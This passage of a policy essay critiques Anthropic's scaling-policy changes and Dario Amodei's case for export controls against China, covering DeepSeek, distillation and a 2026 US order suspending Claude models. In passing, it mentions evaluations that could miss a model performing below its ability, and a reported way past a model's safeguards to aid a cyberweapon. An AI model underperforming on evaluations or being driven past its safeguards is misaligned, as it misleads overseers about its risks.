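The more these decisions depend on judgement, the more it matters who makes them. Under the 2024 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and Amodei, whose company earns money by releasing models, made the final decision.

Anthropic can reply that outsiders supply much of the evidence. Deloitte graded the plans and questioned the models, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration tests them for nuclear and radiological dangers. A separate internal team also critiques the testers' report. The company withholds some weapons results from the public but shares the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. These checks make the evidence harder to distort, but they don't let an outsider overrule the company's decision. Amodei had partly conceded this after the Paris summit, when he asked governments to enforce transparency about such policies.

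In October 2024 Anthropic also reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques matter more because a model that performs below its ability looks safer than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses, but outsiders were relying on it to do so.

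Another complaint, made in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* when Opus 4 came out, was that the company had broken a promise to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it had an ASL-3 model. The complaint was about half right. In March 2025 Anthropic had published thresholds for abilities beyond ASL-3, including substantial help to a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, and it tested Opus 4 against them. But it had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards.

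### The insider footnote

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic for loosening its ASL-3 security requirement. Anthropic made the change in a footnote on 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4.

In its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised to guard against most threats from its own employees, excepting only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote, which Anthropic reprinted in its ASL-3 report, also excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covers theft by the employees best placed to commit it.

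Anthropic calls this a "minor revision" and says it is still working on stronger protection against insiders. "Minor" seems the wrong word, because the company narrowed a requirement just before declaring that it had met it, and nobody outside had to agree. Some of the new controls, such as the second person's approval, do restrict these employees, and nothing suggests that the company removed any protection when it changed the footnote.

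### From a duty to pause to a freedom to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the entire industry, then covers the company's own safety goals and regular risk reports on all its models. In April Anthropic clarified that it can still pause development whenever it thinks fit. Any company can do that, but the policy no longer requires Anthropic to pause if ASL-3 security isn't ready, as the 2024 version did.

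According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, Anthropic explained that its original plan had relied on governments to recognise the dangers as models improved and to work together on reducing them. It counted the early arrival of ASL-3 safeguards and the spread of similar policies to other companies as successes, but said it was still difficult to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. That difficulty is a fair reason to redesign the thresholds, but a weaker reason to give up pausing, because the old burden of proof was meant for cases where a model's abilities were uncertain. A better argument for giving up pausing is that one company's pause achieves little if its competitors carry on.

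In exchange the company accepted more scrutiny. The new policy provides for outside experts to review its risk reports, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic relaxed some of the requirements. It may now divide a report among several reviewers as long as at least one sees each part, and it must show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. These reviews can embarrass the company if its reasoning is poor, but they don't oblige it to stop.

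Critics raised the lost commitment again on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark signed, and the Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

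The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what a safe company would do. Their statement also doesn't show that Anthropic's tests were wrong. Their charge of inconsistency is harder to answer, because Amodei himself predicts that AI may soon build its own successors and has described how his company's models are speeding up the work. Anthropic responds that it can still choose to stop, but the public would then have to trust the company's judgement, which its first policy was supposed to constrain.

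## The race with China

Amodei worries more about the Chinese state than about any other competitor that might carry on if Anthropic paused. The New York Times listed "the A.I. arms race against China" among the topics of the *Hard Fork* episode but did not describe his position. He had explained it in January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, where he defended strict export controls, meaning government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making machines abroad. In Paris, his first demand was that democracies lead in AI. On 10 March, in the event transcribed as CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he called the controls the most important policy for American national security. He also said the economic worries were "just as existential", so he should not be read as putting security above everything else.

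People use the word "race" for three contests: companies compete for customers, states for military power, and developers to reach powerful AI first. A company can win customers with a cheap model that is well behind the best ones, and a state can be strong in drones without building any frontier model. In his essay, Amodei sets aside the contest for customers and argues that whoever reaches powerful AI first will gain military power from it.

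### Why he wants democracies to lead

The argument has four steps:

1. Powerful AI would give the country that controls it an enormous military advantage.
2. An authoritarian lead might never end, because AI can help to build better AI.
3. Chips are the bottleneck. Powerful AI will take millions of them, and export controls can stop China from getting that many in time.
4. A lead gives democracies time to make their own systems safe.

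Amodei doesn't think parity is safe. He wrote that if both countries had powerful AI, China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described weapons such as swarms of millions of autonomous drones and surveillance that could make sense of all the world's electronic communications. He compared a war against a country of geniuses to one between mice and humans. He wrote that powerful AI might weaken nuclear deterrence by locating submarines or attacking the satellites that detect launches, though he admitted that this may not be feasible. His 2024 essay argued that hardware limits how fast intelligence can change the physical world. Drones need factories, so a short lead in AI could end before a country had turned it into weapons.

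A lead also seems unlikely to be permanent. On 5 February 2025 Amodei told the podcast ChinaTalk that a gap of more than two years "isn't feasible". If so, China couldn't stay ahead for longer either. He could answer that AI which builds its own successors would change this, but models are still poor at the invention this would require. He could also argue that a government might use force during a two-year lead to make its position unassailable, but that depends on the government's intentions. He hopes the United States would use its lead to negotiate international rules "from a place of strength", and he fears that Beijing would use one to dominate.

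404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described the choice as between "all powerful American-owned AI" and the Chinese equivalent. Amodei takes the danger of American-owned AI more seriously than this jibe suggests. In 2026 he ranked democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors that worried him. He wanted democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries, and he ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home.

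### What he made of DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, seemed to refute the argument's claim about chips. In December 2024 it released V3, a model it said cost about $6 million to train, and in January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model. Nvidia's shares then fell about 17%, apparently because investors thought good models would need far fewer chips.

Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" to train nine to twelve months earlier. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by roughly a factor of two on the same curve, so a model like V3 could cost an eighth as much as Sonnet and still fit the trend. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3's $6 million was a fifth of that. The exact ratio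 is unknown because Anthropic has not published its figure, but DeepSeek plainly had not done for $6 million what cost others billions.

The $6 million covered one DeepSeek training run, not the company's research. DeepSeek owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, according to reports it had not confirmed. Amodei guessed that the large American developers had two or three times as many. He thought R1 was less impressive than V3. Reinforcement learning was so new that, for a while, several companies could make large gains with little spending.

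Amodei concluded that greater efficiency makes chips more important. In his illustration, $1 million buys a model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, $10 million buys 40% and $100 million buys 60%. A discovery that halves costs cuts the price of the 40% model to $5 million, but it also lets the developer with $100 million build a better model than before. Developers spend the savings on smarter models, so the developer with more chips stays ahead.

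This argument holds for relative position, but efficiency also lets a poorer rival reach any fixed level of ability, and a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if it is a year behind the best. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against giving out information about biological weapons, although he did not think the model was dangerous yet. Chip controls can delay a model like that but can't make its developer add safeguards.

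### Smuggling, Huawei and Nvidia's complaint

The reported mix of DeepSeek's chips gave Amodei some support. Perhaps 10,000 were H100s, which the US had always banned from China, so someone had probably smuggled them or bought them through a front company. Nvidia had designed the H800 to satisfy the 2022 rules and could sell it to China until the government closed the loophole in 2023. The H20 was still legal to export there, and Amodei wanted it banned too. He argued that traders can hide $1 billion of chips but not $100 billion. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he valued five million smuggled chips at about $20 billion. His DeepSeek figures imply a price of $20,000 per chip, which would make the total $100 billion and strengthen his argument.

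ChinaTalk's host raised with Amodei Nvidia's objection that every chip America refuses to sell creates demand for chips from Huawei, the main Chinese maker. Amodei conceded at CFR that the controls may stimulate China's industry. He put Huawei about four years behind and expected it to catch up over ten to twenty years, which he considers "almost irrelevant" because he thinks the critical period will end by 2030 at the latest. This argument gets weaker the longer powerful AI is delayed. In January 2026 he added that he would oppose sales even on a longer timescale, because China is determined to build its own chips whatever America sells. If he is right about Chinese policy, America would give up its advantage by selling chips and gain little in return.

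Nvidia has also accused him of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. Amodei called the claim that he wants to control the industry an "outrageous lie", according to Fortune (2025), and said he wanted a "race to the top" in which companies compete to build safer systems. He has since pointed out that the transparency laws Anthropic supported in California and New York exempt companies with annual revenue under $500 million. This is a good answer to the charge that he wants to burden start-ups, but he still has an interest in chip controls because they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell the chips, so neither company's motives settle the argument.

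### Whether talk of a race makes it worse

ChinaTalk's host reminded Amodei that people concerned about AI safety, himself included, had warned for years against racing. A government that believes it is in a race has a reason to hurry, which gives its rival a reason to hurry too. Amodei replied that the worst case is two countries neck and neck, since neither could slow down without falling behind. A country can stay ahead by accelerating or by slowing its rival, and export controls let it rely more on slowing its rival.

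Amodei supported trying to cooperate with China but expected little from it. He had heard that American officials who raised AI safety with Beijing found little interest. He thought treaties might make things "10% safer", and that only compelling evidence of a danger to everyone would achieve more. He told those who want a pause that they should first produce that evidence. By 2026 he saw some chance of agreement on biological weapons, because dictatorships don't want bioterrorism either.

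His reply underestimates how politicians use the idea of a race. In 2026, President Trump delayed an order creating a voluntary reporting system for advanced models because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Anthropic's own message is more careful. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Congress that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient", and he also discussed misuse and AI systems that act against their creators' intentions (Clark, 2025). But a government can easily accept that winning is necessary and ignore the warning that it is not sufficient.

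### Export controls on Claude

On 12 June 2026 the United States used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He doubted that the controls covered remote use, since the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to such use.

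David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. But in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new frontier models. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day. Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

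Days before the order, Amodei (2026) argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should have the power to block dangerous models. He also asked for mandatory outside testing and protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", neither of which the order included. In January, he had still wanted to begin with transparency rules.

The order also ran against his reasoning about trade with China. He had told ChinaTalk that American companies could rent Chinese users access to a model for work such as drug development while blocking military uses, because the supplier keeps the model and can cut off access. Buyers of chips, by contrast, can use them to produce one model after another. Washington had now cut off rented access for every foreign customer, including allies. An industry source in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*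 (2026) predicted that customers abroad would be slower to commit to American AI. Some of them now have a reason to prefer models they can download and keep, many of the best of which are Chinese.

### Open weights and distillation

American companies are also choosing Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) that companies chose the models for their low cost, easy customisation and good performance. In February 2025 Amodei had called the availability of weights mostly "a red herring" and said he saw no evidence that customers preferred open models for their own sake. These companies' choices count against his judgement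 about customers, but they are little evidence of who will reach powerful AI first.

Chinese developers have come within months of the American frontier with fewer chips, perhaps partly through distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models to build competitors. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap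 has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Amodei now says distillation is partly a way around the chip controls, according to a summary by baeke.info (2026). He thinks it can bring China within months of the frontier but not past it, which is plausible because a company that learns from a stronger model needs someone else to build it first. He wants action against large-scale distillation, tighter chip controls and testing of all sufficiently capable models. He rejects a ban on open weights, though he admits a ban would protect American companies from competition.

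### How large a lead, and who would spend it

Amodei's plan requires a large enough lead over China. He told ChinaTalk that with a two-year lead, America might spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. If the lead were only six months, that safety work would use up all of it.

By his own figures, a two-year lead would be hard to keep. If the cost of a given ability falls fourfold a year, a rival with one sixteenth of the leader's chips, and no new ones, can match the leader's present model in two years, because 4 × 4 is 16. A rival with a third to a half as many chips needs only six to ten months, close to the seven to ten months by which he thought V3 trailed. Distillation, theft or additional chips would shorten these times. The present gap of some months is far short of what he wanted, but it isn't a fair test of the controls he proposed. In January 2026 he complained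 that American policymakers had largely rejected his proposals on chips and regulation, though he also wrote in a footnote that chip controls "appear to mostly just work".

Wanting a lead is consistent with wanting caution if the lead comes from slowing the rival and the leader uses it for safety. Amodei has acknowledged since 2025 that the two aims are in tension, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he called the tension "genuine". He described the lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully, and thought it could last a few years at most. But he also supports acceleration. In an October 2025 statement on American AI leadership, he backed Trump's efforts to expand energy supply "in order to win the AI race".

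A longer lead over China would give American companies more time for safety work, but nothing obliges them to use it that way. They also compete with each other, and a company that spent six months on safety would fall behind its American rivals before it fell behind China. Amodei wants a law that binds them all, but Congress has not passed one, and Anthropic has dropped its own promise to pause.
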